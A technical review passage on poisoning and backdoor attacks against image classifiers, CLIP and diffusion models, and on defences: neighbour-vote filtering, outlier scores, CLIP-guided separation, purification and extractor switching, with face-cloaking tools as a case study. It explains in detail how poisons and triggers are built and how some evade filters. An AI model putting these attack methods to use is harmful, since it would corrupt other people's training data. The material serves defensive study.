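
### Letting the neighbours vote

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this trace into a filter:

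1. The trainer computes the features of every training picture.
2. For each picture, the trainer finds the k pictures with the nearest features.
3. If the picture's own label is not the most common one among these neighbours, the trainer drops the picture.

Suppose two altered images of hooks lie among images of fish, and k is 3. Each hook's nearest neighbours are the other hook and two fish. Most are fish, so the trainer drops the hook. With four altered hooks, all three neighbours could be hooks, and the trainer would keep the poison. Raising k to 9 would make the neighbours three hooks and six fish, so the trainer would drop each hook again.

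Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to more than twice the number of poisoned images. The trainer doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues suggest using one to two times the size of the largest class. A much larger k takes in more neighbors from other classes, and the filter then removes too many clean images.

They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against feature collision and the attack by Zhu and colleagues, which surrounds the target with several poisons. They counted only sets of poisons that succeeded when no defence was used.

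| Filter | Feature collision: poisons removed, of 800 | Clean images lost | Surrounding attack: poisons removed, of 510 | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 799 | 0.6% | 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from the class average | 395 | 1.0% | 509 | 9.1% |
| Boundary fitted around each class | 168 | 1.0% | 114 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 | 10.0% | 47 | 10.0% |

After the neighbour vote, neither attack ever succeeded. Each test of the surrounding attack used about 500 training pictures, five of them poisoned, so the filter discarded about 21 clean pictures to remove the five poisoned ones. Its precision was about 19%, but the trained classifiers still reached 93.9% accuracy.

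The poisoner in the surrounding attack did not know the trainer's weights, and two of the eight architectures were not among the surrogates. The filter worked on all eight, but each trainer filtered with the same extractor that the classifier would use. With a frozen extractor, this helps protect the trainer, because poison has to land near its target in that extractor's feature space to do harm, and there its neighbours can outvote it. Poison that doesn't transfer may escape the filter, but it does no harm.

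A trainer who filters with one extractor and trains with another loses this safeguard, because the filter's extractor may not detect the poison. Peri and colleagues did not test such a mismatch, but CLIP fails to detect most Nightshade images, which shows that this problem can occur.

The filter also needs an extractor that has not yet trained on the poison. Peri and colleagues first trained theirs on clean images, using 48,000 for the surrounding attack. Someone who trains from random weights on scraped images has no such extractor.

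The filter missed more of the poison when the target's class had less than about 70% as many pictures as the others, because there were too few fish pictures to outvote the hook pictures. Copying the fish pictures until the classes were equal in size brought the filter's success rate back to nearly 100%.

A poisoner could try to win the neighbour vote by adding more poisons. With 50 pictures per class and k at 50, that would take about 26, half as many as a whole class. The poisoner could also arrange the poisons better. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes an attack that withstood the vote much better than the older surrounding attack, as long as the trainer chose less aggressive settings. It was also much faster, taking seven minutes to compute ten poisons instead of 603.

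### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP's training data

Captioned pictures from the web have no class labels, so filters that rely on a vote among labels can't be used. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how isolated each picture is. The paper studies backdoors in CLIP itself. The poisoner adds a trigger, such as a small black-and-white patch, to some pictures and gives them captions about bananas. A CLIP model trained on these pairs then matches any picture with the patch to "banana". Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs can be enough. That is about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs that Huang and colleagues could still download from CC3M, a public collection of captioned pictures.

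Their detector uses the distance from a picture q to its k-th nearest neighbour, written k-dist(q). The *simplified local outlier factor*, or SLOF, compares this distance with the same distance for each of q's neighbours o:

SLOF(q) = average over the k neighbours o of k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

Suppose k is 3, a picture's third-nearest neighbour is 6 units away, and the same distance for its three nearest neighbours is 2, 2 and 3. Dividing 6 by each of these gives 3, 3 and 2, so the picture's score is their average, about 2.7. A picture gets a score of 1 if its surroundings are as crowded as those of its neighbours. A variant called DAO also adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

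Poisoned pictures are isolated even though their shared trigger draws them together, partly because the detector compares each picture with a random batch of about 2,000 pairs instead of the whole collection. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, most batches contain no poison, so a poisoned picture's 16 nearest neighbours are nearly always clean and far away. SLOF still worked almost perfectly at 5%, when a batch has about 100 poisoned pictures, so poisoned pictures must also lie further from one another than clean ones do. At 10%, SLOF did only slightly better than guessing with k at 16, but almost perfectly with k at 256.

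Huang and colleagues compute the features with an encoder trained on the suspect data, whereas Peri and colleagues needed one that had not seen the poison. The choice depends on the attack. A feature-collision poison targets an extractor that already exists, so its features are outliers even before any training on the poison. A clean CLIP model represents a small trigger patch as just a detail of the picture. The encoder moves all pictures with the patch into a separate region only after it has learned the trigger.

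The method's detection step takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the encoder takes about 100 GPU-hours.

The table shows how the detector did with two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The false positive rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned images.

| Trigger | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: false positives, SLOF | Transformer: attack success | Transformer: false positives, SLOF | Transformer: false positives, k-dist alone |
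|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.25% | 99.8% | 22.91% | 6.23% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 11.23% | 19.0% | 79.08% | 84.17% |
| Colour filter | 78.7% | 0.27% | 41.4% | 12.77% | 1.23% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 0.30% | 12.2% | 22.06% | 4.83% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9% | 0.03% | 95.8% | 62.72% | 0.07% |
| Wave pattern | 67.3% | 0.04% | 82.9% | 13.00% | 0.15% |

SLOF found nearly all the poison on the ResNet-50 with few false positives, except when the poisoner put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. It did much worse on the transformer. The attack's strength doesn't explain this, because the faint overlay succeeded 95.8% of the time and was still hard for SLOF to find. The plain distance did better than SLOF on the transformer for five of the six triggers, so a trainer can't assume that the more refined score is safer.

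Huang and colleagues suggest that trainers find the poisoned images with a ResNet-50 and then train any encoder they like on the rest. This should work for triggers that both encoders learn, but the ResNet-50 could miss a trigger that only a transformer would learn.

They tested the filter by removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining a ResNet-50 from scratch. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the overlay attack's fell from 75.9% to 0.6%. The colour-filter attack still succeeded 9.6% of the time. When the poisoner used three triggers with three different targets, 15% of attacks still succeeded.

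Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one point, but these models classified only about 17% of ImageNet correctly to begin with, so the test might not reveal much damage. Another test fitted a linear classifier to the features. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell by three points in one case and by less than about one point in the others. For the plain patch, removing only 1% of the pairs was enough.

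Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds the SLOF score of the poisoned pictures to CLIP's training objective, to make them look less isolated. The detector found every poisoned picture. But this attacker controls the training, which a poisoner who only uploads pictures can't do. They did not test perturbations that would spread the triggered pictures out among the clean ones.

### An accidental backdoor

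When Huang and colleagues ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison, the highest-ranked pictures included placeholders for images that were no longer available. Their presence helps explain why removing a tenth of the data did so little harm.

They also found 798 nearly identical pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Nobody is known to have planted these pictures, but they make up about 0.03% of the pairs, three times the share that a deliberate patch attack needs.

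To test whether CLIP had learned the cake as a trigger, Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would pull any picture's features towards those of the cake caption. When they pasted the pattern onto ImageNet pictures, their own model matched the pictures to that caption 92.38% of the time. The same search on a public OpenCLIP model, trained on the larger CC12M dataset, gave 98.92%.

Such a search might find a strong pattern for any caption, so they repeated it for a great white shark. The two shark patterns worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the cake search started from a picture of a birthday cake and the shark searches started from random values. Still, the gap is large enough that an accidental backdoor is the more likely explanation.

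A false positive rate would count these cakes as clean pictures wrongly flagged. The trainer would still do well to remove most of them.

### Using a model the poison never touched

A trainer can also bring in an extractor from outside. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, used a public CLIP model to check the training data of an ordinary image classifier. They give every picture x with label y two scores:

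CLIP score = −log p_CLIP(y | x)

Classifier score = −log p_classifier(y | x)

Both scores measure error. CLIP's score is about 0.1 if it gives the label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives the label 1%. The trainer trains the classifier on the suspect data, and the classifier's score comes from early in that training, after five passes through the data.

A high CLIP score suggests a wrong label. Many backdoor attacks put a trigger on a picture of, say, a dog and label it "aeroplane". The suspect classifier learns to accept this label because of the trigger. CLIP has never trained on these pairs, so it still recognises a dog. The score also works when the poisoner changes only the labels, which leaves no perturbation for a detector like LightShed to find.

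CLIP can't detect poisoned pictures whose labels are correct, because a picture of an aeroplane with a trigger added still matches the label "aeroplane". The caption-alignment filter missed much of Nightshade's poison for the same reason. Xu and colleagues therefore also flag pictures with unusually low classifier error. A trigger is easier to learn than the features of an aeroplane, so the classifier's error on triggered pictures drops early in training.

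The classifier score is less suitable for training CLIP itself, because the error on a pair depends on which other pairs are in the batch. Huang and colleagues tried a detector based on low training error, and it did worse than random guessing on the patch trigger.

Xu and colleagues give conflicting cutoffs. The ones that fit the rest of their description flag the worst tenth of the data on each score and treat about 70% of the data as clean. The researchers then retrain the classifier on the clean part and train it to unlearn the labels of the flagged part, with CLIP's predictions as a guide. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy on clean pictures rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The extra work took less than three minutes.

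These figures measure detection and retraining together, so they don't show how well the two scores find poison on their own. After retraining on the clean part alone, attacks still succeeded 86.3% of the time. That retraining started from the poisoned classifier, which may have kept the backdoor even if the clean part contained no poison.

The method also depends on CLIP recognising the subject. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP identified the right digit only 13.4% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. An attack that hides its trigger in slightly coarser colours and changes the label still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. The defence reduced the success rates of two other attacks on the same photographs to 0.1% and 8.6%, because the classifier score exposed them.

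Low accuracy alone doesn't make the defence fail. CLIP reached only 17.2% accuracy on a set of 211 countries, yet the defence held attack success below 10%. But random guessing would give about 0.5%, so CLIP's predictions still carried a good deal of information.

An outside model may have a backdoor of its own, as the birthday cakes suggest. Xu and colleagues tested CLIP models with a patch backdoor, including one with the same trigger and target as the poisoned data. The defence still worked, mainly because the classifier score alone can find such a simple patch. A subtler trigger present in both models would be a harder test.

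They also tested poisoners who knew about the defence and weakened or partly masked the trigger, or mixed features from two classes in one picture. These attacks succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. None of them perturbed the pictures to fool CLIP itself, which is the attack that should worry Xu and colleagues most, since it let mislabelled images past an alignment filter in the experiments on captioning models.

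The defence might also miss feature collision, which was not among the eleven attacks, because an altered image would probably not stand out on either score. An altered hook has the right label, so its CLIP score should be low. Its features resemble a fish's, so it should be harder, not easier, for the classifier to learn than an ordinary hook.

### Cleaning every picture instead

A trainer who can't rely on detecting poisoned images can treat all the images instead. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with two kinds of generative model.

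One is an *energy-based model*, which gives each picture x a number E(x), the energy. Natural pictures get low values. The trainer repeatedly applies a step of the form

x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) · ε

where η is the step size and ε is fresh random noise. The middle term moves the picture towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling on the nearest low point. With too many steps, the picture would drift into a different one. Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureEBM*, a companion paper, therefore stop partway. In the PureGen tests, poisoned pictures came closest to their clean originals after about 150 steps.

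The other is a diffusion model, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it, as DiffPure does. Bhat and colleagues trained it on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, which made it worse at generating pictures from scratch but better at cleaning existing ones.

Bhat and colleagues report that the cleaning has minimal impact on how well a classifier trained on the cleaned pictures handles new ones.

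The tests included gradient matching, an attack in which the poisoner perturbs images so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the target image with a wrong label. The poison doesn't have to lie near the target in feature space, so a neighbour vote may miss it. Purification doesn't depend on where the poison lies in feature space.

Bhat and colleagues also report that PureGen still works when the generative model's own training data contains poison or differs greatly from the images it has to clean. If so, the trainer doesn't need the clean starting collection that Peri and colleagues needed.

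The main drawback of purification is that it has to process every picture, and it changes the clean ones too. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes an alternative to diffusion that replaces each picture's features with the nearest entries from a fixed list and rebuilds the picture from those. A perturbation too small to change which entry is nearest disappears, much as small values do when JPEG rounds them. According to the paper, this takes one pass through the network and is about 50 times faster than diffusion methods. Attacks succeeded between 0% and 1.64% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was between 91% and 95%. Other teams got about 94.6% from untreated CIFAR-10 pictures, so the loss in accuracy is between zero and about 3.6 points.

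For a large collection with very little poison, speed could determine whether to clean every image or look for outliers. DiffPure took 45 seconds per image in the captioning experiments. At that rate, cleaning the 2.3 million CC3M pictures would take more than three years on one graphics card. Training an encoder and running the outlier detector would take about four days.

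## Changing the feature extractor: face recognition, image generators and mobile networks

A trainer can switch to another feature extractor without altering any pictures, whereas cleaning 2.3 million of them can take years. After the switch, poison computed on a different surrogate may have no effect. The clearest evidence comes from face recognition, where researchers have tested the same cloaks against seven extractors.

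### How Fawkes cloaks a face

Fawkes comes from the University of Chicago group that later built Glaze and Nightshade. The poisoner posts photographs of their own face, and the trainer scrapes them to build a face recogniser. The poisoner can cloak these photographs, but not those that a stranger or a security camera takes later. The cloak therefore has to make the recogniser associate the poisoner's name with the wrong features, so that it fails to identify them in uncloaked photographs.

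*Fawkes* (2020) describes the method in two steps:

1. Fawkes takes photographs of several other people from a public collection and computes each person's average features. It picks as the target the person whose average is farthest from the features of the poisoner's photographs.
2. For each of the poisoner's photographs x, it picks a photograph t of the target person and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

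‖F(x+δ) − F(t)‖ + λ · max(DSSIM(x, x+δ) − ρ, 0)

DSSIM (structural dissimilarity) estimates how different two pictures look, ρ is the amount of visible change allowed, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Nightshade later used nearly the same formula with LPIPS in place of DSSIM.

The target person doesn't have to be in the recogniser. Suppose each photograph had only one feature, with a value of 10 for the poisoner's real photographs, 85 for the cloaked ones and 30 for those of another person in the recogniser. A new photograph of the poisoner, at 10, is 75 away from the cloaked ones and 20 away from the other person's, so the recogniser gives the other person's name. If the only other person had a value of 95, the recogniser would still identify the poisoner correctly. The cloak works better when the recogniser includes more people. In one test, its success rate rose from 68% with two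 people to over 99% with more than six.

### The same extractor and a different one

When the trainer and the poisoner used the same extractor, the recogniser misidentified the poisoner every time, for all four extractors tested in the Fawkes paper. When the trainer used a different extractor, an ordinary cloak moved the features only slightly towards the target. The paper shows this in a plot for one pair of extractors and gives no success rate.

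To address this, the team computed the cloak on an adversarially trained extractor. Small changes affect such an extractor less, so the search has to find changes that are more likely to affect other extractors too. These *robust cloaks* succeeded at least 95% of the time for every combination of surrogate and target extractors in the main test.

The team also tried both kinds of cloak on three commercial services. The table gives the percentage of new photographs that each service failed to identify.

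| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0 | 34 | 100 |
| Face++ | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The ordinary cloak's results show how much can depend on the extractor. All the figures come from photographs of one team member's face, 50 for training the service and 32 for testing it. *LowKey* (2021), the paper on a rival cloak, criticises the test for using only 50 images. It also objects that Fawkes assumes the trainer will train a model on each person's photographs. It adds that a real search often returns a list of candidates, so a cloak should keep the person off the whole list.

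Filters did badly against robust cloaks when the trainer used the poisoner's extractor. Blurring lowered the recogniser's accuracy on other people by up to 18%, while the cloak still worked more than 98% of the time. Noise didn't help either. JPEG compression weakened the cloak but reduced accuracy on other people by more. This is like the four-pixel example with extractor B, where the blur weakened both the poison and the picture.

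Changing the extractor worked better. When the trainer used a different extractor with 20 rounds of adversarial training, compared with three for the poisoner's, the cloak's success rate fell to 64%. A more visible cloak, with a DSSIM above 0.01, raised it back to 100%.

### Training on cloaked faces

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey against trainers who respond to them. LowKey computes its cloaks on several extractors together and, according to *Ulixes* (2020), uses blurred images to make the cloaks more robust.

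The researchers used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, they cloaked every photograph of one celebrity that the trainer would collect. The recogniser compared the features of a new photograph with those of every collected one and returned the name on the closest match. With the WebFace extractor, it misidentified 55% to 77% of the cloaked celebrities' new photographs, compared with 8% for people without cloaks.

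The trainer's first response was to run the cloaking tools on photographs of 265 other people and continue training WebFace to assign the cloaked and uncloaked versions of each photograph to the same person. After this training, the error rate for cloaked people was no higher than for anyone else. The new extractor also withstood the cloaks on PubFig, another celebrity collection that it had not trained on.

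This contradicts an early defence of Fawkes. The chief executive of Clearview, a face-recognition company, had suggested using Fawkes to improve the company's model. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*, Ben Zhao of the Fawkes team replied that this resembled adversarial training, which "does not work against a poisoning attack". But the trainer's task here is easier than in ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker computes a new perturbation whenever the model changes, because the cloaks on the collected photographs stay the same.

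The trainer can also use such pairs to train a detector. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of 25 people and tested it on photographs of 20 others, half of them cloaked. Its recall and precision were both 99.8% for LowKey and for Fawkes at full strength. A detector trained only on Fawkes detected 99.8% of LowKey photographs, but one trained only on LowKey detected 43.9% of Fawkes photographs. Training on both is safer if the trainer doesn't know which tool a poisoner used.

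Training on cloaked pictures may be a less effective countermeasure for image generators. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, reports that Glaze withstood it. Glaze's protection fell at first, then rose again as the robust training continued. Shan helped design Glaze, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Switching to an unfamiliar recogniser

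The trainer's other response was to ignore the cloaks and use another recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes (0.3 from July 2020 and 1.0 from April 2021). The table shows where each cloak raised the error rate substantially.

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | No | Yes | Yes |
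| Celeb1M | No | Yes, to 100% | Yes |
| MagFace | No | No | Yes |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | No | No | Only to 16% |

Fawkes 0.3 worked only on WebFace, the extractor it had used as its surrogate. This is hard to reconcile with the success rates of at least 95% its designers reported. The classifier may explain part of the gap. The designers had trained a linear classifier on a frozen extractor, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that such classifiers are easier to poison. With Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey, linear classifiers had error rates of at least 93%, compared with 73% to 77% for closest-match recognisers and for networks trained as a whole. That difference seems too small to explain why Fawkes 0.3 failed on six extractors.

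Adapting CLIP to faces took some care. The original model identified 83% of uncloaked photographs, and LowKey raised its error rate only to 29%. More training on faces brought its accuracy above 95% but destroyed most of its resistance to the cloak. Averaging the two sets of weights kept much of both:

θ = 0.6 · θ_adapted + 0.4 · θ_original

LowKey cloaks roughly doubled this model's error rate, from 8% to 16%, but a person who is still recognized 84% of the time has little protection.

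The trainer can use two extractors to avoid accepting CLIP's lower accuracy for everyone. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a system that runs MagFace first and switches to a more resistant extractor only if the closest match is weak. Fewer than 2% of clean photographs needed the second step, and overall accuracy was at least as high as with MagFace alone.

The dates suggest that the trainer needed an extractor the poisoner hadn't planned for, but not necessarily one newer than the cloak, because MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The researchers draw a slightly different conclusion, presenting these results as evidence that a trainer can defeat a cloak by waiting for a better recogniser.

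A separate test with adversarial examples measured the effect of time more directly. The researchers perturbed ImageNet pictures to fool four networks that were available in 2015, then tested later networks on them. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the perturbed pictures correctly, compared with 76% of the clean ones. For a vision transformer from October 2020, the figures were 57% and 83%. The perturbations had clearly weakened, but they still lowered the transformer's accuracy by 26 points, so the researchers' description of them as "near-ineffective" is too strong. The decline was also uneven. One network from 2018 classified 49% of the perturbed pictures correctly, more than any of the four networks from 2019.

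### Why a published photograph can't be updated

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that cloaking faces can't become an ordinary arms race, because the trainer always moves last. In each round of the contest they describe, the poisoner posts photographs with the best cloak available, and the trainer saves them. If the trainer later finds an extractor that resists that cloak, they can use the saved photographs and ignore everything posted since. Improving later cloaks doesn't help, because a person's face changes slowly enough for old photographs to identify them years later.

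A cloak has to fool every future extractor, while the trainer needs only one that resists it. That extractor can still be vulnerable to new perturbations, as CLIP is. The trainer can test whether an extractor resists the cloak by running the old cloaking tool on photographs of known people.

In early 2021, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, the Fawkes team saw signs that Microsoft had trained Azure against Fawkes's cloaks. Janssen and Carton (2021) also reported that every cloaking level failed in their tests on Azure. The Fawkes team then updated the tool so that it fooled Azure again. Emily Wenger, one of its developers, called this back-and-forth a "cat-and-mouse arms race" in remarks reported by NDTV.

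The update protected new photographs, but it couldn't change those already posted. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the case of a person who had cloaked half of their photographs with Fawkes 0.3 and half with 1.0. On Celeb1M, the error rate was 100% with version 1.0 alone but only 6% with the mixture, because the recogniser needed only one close match and the photographs cloaked with 0.3 provided it. A single uncloaked photograph among the cloaked ones also greatly weakened the protection.

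Most people already have uncloaked photographs online, so a trainer could collect only photographs from before the first cloaking tools and match new ones against those. Someone with no old photographs might stay protected until a resistant extractor appears. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also mention adding a secret random element to each person's cloak, which might stop a trainer from learning the cloak from other people's photographs. Nobody had built such a cloak, and a new extractor could still defeat it.

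In face recognition, the poison did not work on extractors outside the family it was designed for. The filters failed when the trainer used the same extractor as the poisoner.

### Generators that work on pixels

A latent diffusion model compresses pictures with an encoder, which a poisoner can attack. *Pixel-space diffusion models* add noise to the picture itself and learn to remove it, without compressing the picture first. They have no such encoder, so a cloak that works by shifting the encoder's features cannot affect them that way.

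Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested whether a poisoner could attack the denoiser of a pixel-space model instead. They looked for the δ that maximises

average of ‖ε − ε̂(√α · (x+δ) + √(1−α) · ε)‖²

where ε is random noise, ε̂ is the denoiser's guess and α sets the noise level. For a latent model, the encoder's output F(x+δ) takes the place of x+δ. They then asked each model to edit the perturbed pictures by adding some noise and removing it again. The table gives the FID of the edited pictures, which is higher when the perturbation disrupts the editing more.

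| Generator | Works on | No perturbation | Up to 4/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Compressed pictures | 44 | 114 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Compressed pictures | 45 | 113 | 226 |
| DiT | Compressed pictures | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

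Xue and Chen computed each perturbation on the same generator they tested it on, so poor transfer between models can't explain the difference. Even a poisoner with full knowledge of a pixel-space model barely affected it. Two stronger attacks also failed on pixel-space models, though Xue and Chen show those results only as sample pictures. The attack worked on both DiT, which uses a transformer, and Stable Diffusion, which doesn't, so the type of denoiser probably doesn't explain the difference either.

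Xue and Chen attribute the vulnerability to the encoder, which can enlarge a perturbation up to tenfold. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a change of 16/255 of the range is about 0.125. With α at 0.5, the perturbation adds about 0.09 to a pixel, while the typical noise is 0.71. If an encoder first enlarged the perturbation tenfold, the perturbation would add 0.89, more than the noise. A denoiser learns to handle noise of many strengths, and small changes to its input seem to make little difference to its output.

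The row for DeepFloyd's second stage is weaker evidence than the others. This stage works on a 256 by 256 pixel picture and uses a 64 by 64 pixel copy as a guide. Xue and Chen perturbed the large picture but left the guide clean. A trainer who scraped a poisoned picture would have to make the guide from it, so the guide might also contain some of the perturbation.

These tests concern editing with generators that are already trained. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports small experiments with fine-tuning, which is closer to poisoning. The attack became much less effective when it could not use the encoder's gradients, which supports Xue and Chen's view that the encoder is the weak part.

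### Cleaning pictures with a pixel-space model

A generator that perturbations hardly affect can also clean pictures for another generator. Xue and Chen call their method PDM-Pure. It uses the second and third stages of DeepFloyd:

1. The trainer shrinks the perturbed picture to one copy of 256 by 256 pixels and another of 64 by 64.
2. The second stage adds a little noise to the larger copy and removes it, with the smaller copy as a guide.
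3. The third stage enlarges the result to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the trainer shrinks it to the size needed.

The researchers tested this on 512-by-512-pixel pictures perturbed with AdvDM, a cloak against latent diffusion models, and then edited the cleaned pictures with a latent model. Without a cloak, the FID was 166.

| Cleaning method | FID of the edited pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 297 |
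| JPEG compression | 296 |
| Adding and removing noise with a latent model | 300 |
| Adv-Clean, a smoothing filter | 243 |
| Cropping and enlarging | 210 |
| GrIDPure, with an older pixel-space model | 200 |
| PDM-Pure | 161 |

The latent model and PDM-Pure both add noise and remove it, so comparing them shows how much the choice of model matters. Xue and Chen attribute the latent model's failure to the cloak transferring well between models of this type. But Hönig and colleagues improved results against three cloaks by using SDXL, which is also a latent model, and FLUX cleaned Mist's cloak in tests by Pleimling and colleagues. Xue and Chen therefore go too far in concluding that latent models can't purify pictures. A latent model may be usable if the cloak has little effect on its particular encoder.

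Small differences in FID can be due to chance, so PDM-Pure's score of 161 doesn't mean that cleaning improved on the originals. Because shrinking a large picture to 256 pixels discards detail, Xue and Chen clean larger pictures one patch at a time. They show examples in which fine-tuning and textual inversion worked normally on the cleaned pictures, but give no scores for those tasks.

### Why Nightshade may still work on DeepFloyd

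The Nightshade paper reported success on DeepFloyd, the pixel-space generator that Xue and Chen could barely disturb. Every success rate in the paper's transfer table was at least 72%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things.

Xue and Chen perturbed a picture and used a trained generator to edit it. The generator's weights stayed fixed, and a good edit required only that the denoiser still worked on that picture. Shan and colleagues continued training DeepFloyd on data that included poisoned pictures. Each picture could change the weights slightly, and these changes could add up over many training steps. The generator could then show the wrong concept even if it still removed noise well.

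The perturbations also served different purposes. Xue and Chen maximised the denoiser's error, while Nightshade makes an image's features resemble those of an anchor image. Some of that resemblance may be visible in the pixels, just as Zhu and colleagues found parts of a fish in their altered images of hooks. If so, a pixel-space generator could learn it without an encoder.

That explanation is untested, and DeepFloyd's design is a reason to doubt it. Its first stage works at 64 by 64 pixels, so a 512 by 512 picture must first be shrunk by a factor of eight in each direction. Averaging each 8-by-8 block of pixels would remove most fine patterns, though not broad ones. The outside test of Nightshade by Lee and colleagues used the Stable Diffusion encoder, so it can't settle the question. A better test would continue training DeepFloyd on the poisoned pictures and, separately, on their clean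 originals, at several doses.

### Generators with newer encoders

Many current generators still compress pictures, but with different encoders. *Copying As Defense* (2026) compares two of them. The encoder of FLUX.1 Kontext shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction and stores 16 numbers at each position. FIBO Edit uses an encoder designed for video, which shrinks the picture sixteenfold in each direction and stores 48 numbers at each position. A 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes 65,536 numbers in the first and 49,152 in the second, so matching features is a different problem for each encoder.

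Attacks on these generators therefore usually start from the generator's own encoder. *Copying As Defense* describes a separate version of the PhotoGuard cloak for each generator. The cloak pushes the encoder's output towards its output for a plain grey picture. Kim and colleagues computed new BlurGuard cloaks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Such tests can show that newer encoders are vulnerable, but not whether a cloak made for an older encoder still works on them.

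Cloaks transfer more easily between models in the same family. *VETO* (2026) reports that cloaks computed on a compact version of FLUX.2 still protected pictures against versions with different numerical precision or additional style training, and against a smaller model from the same family. A trainer therefore can't expect much benefit from using a variant of the generator that the poisoner used.

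*Purify Once, Edit Freely* describes another cleaning method, VAE-Trans, which replaces only the encoder with a modified one and keeps the decoder. Passing a cloaked picture through both rebuilds it as an ordinary picture, without the features the cloak was designed to produce. A developer who retrains an encoder between releases can cause the same effect by accident.

In image editing, poison that worked on latent generators failed on pixel-space generators, even after it was recomputed. However, Nightshade reports success in poisoning DeepFloyd, a pixel-space model, during training, so trainers have less reason to rely on pixel-space models for protection.

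### Filters on mobile networks

The extractor can also determine whether a filter works. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, compared an ordinary network with two that are common on phones and cameras. They showed adversarial examples to trained networks but did not train on them, so the results apply to poisoning only by analogy.

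Mobile networks save computation by splitting each filtering step in two. An ordinary layer combines neighbouring positions and all its channels at once. A *depthwise-separable* layer first filters each channel separately, then mixes the channels at each position. With 128 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, an ordinary layer has 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights, while the split version has 9 × 128 + 128 × 128 = 17,536.

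Mukta and colleagues took 500 pictures that all three networks classified correctly. They attacked each network with a single step, x + ε · sign(∇ℓ), which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the error. The attacker knew the network but not the filter. The table shows how often each of six filters restored the correct class against the weakest attack (ε = 0.001). The last column gives EfficientNetB0's accuracy on filtered clean pictures. All figures are percentages.

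| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 | EfficientNetB0, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four bits per colour channel | 52.23 | 16.30 | 0.20 | 57.0 |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.21 | 25.99 | 0.00 | 78.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 29.09 | 17.62 | 0.40 | 63.2 |
| Median filter, 5×5 | 22.08 | 13.22 | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.08 | 18.28 | 0.60 | 80.4 |
| Halving the size and enlarging | 15.71 | 5.51 | 0.40 | 73.4 |

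The best result for ResNet50, the ordinary network, was twice as good as MobileNetV2's, and EfficientNetB0 hardly recovered at all. At higher settings of ε, no filter restored even 9% of MobileNetV2's images. Those settings are more relevant to poisoning, because rounding the values for an ordinary image file would erase a change as small as 0.001. On the study's scale from −1 to 1, that is about an eighth of one of the usual 256 levels.

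Mukta and colleagues found no significant link between how much of the image a filter preserved, measured by PSNR, and recovery on either ResNet50 or MobileNetV2. However, they tested too few settings to rule one out.

Their explanation is that filtering each channel separately concentrates the perturbation in patterns that closely match the network's decision boundaries. A filter weakens these patterns but leaves enough to mislead the network. ResNet50's shortcut connections carry coarse information past some layers, which might help it recover after a filter disrupts the fine detail. The researchers have not tested this explanation. MobileNetV2 also has shortcut connections, and three networks that differ in many other ways are too few to show which difference matters.

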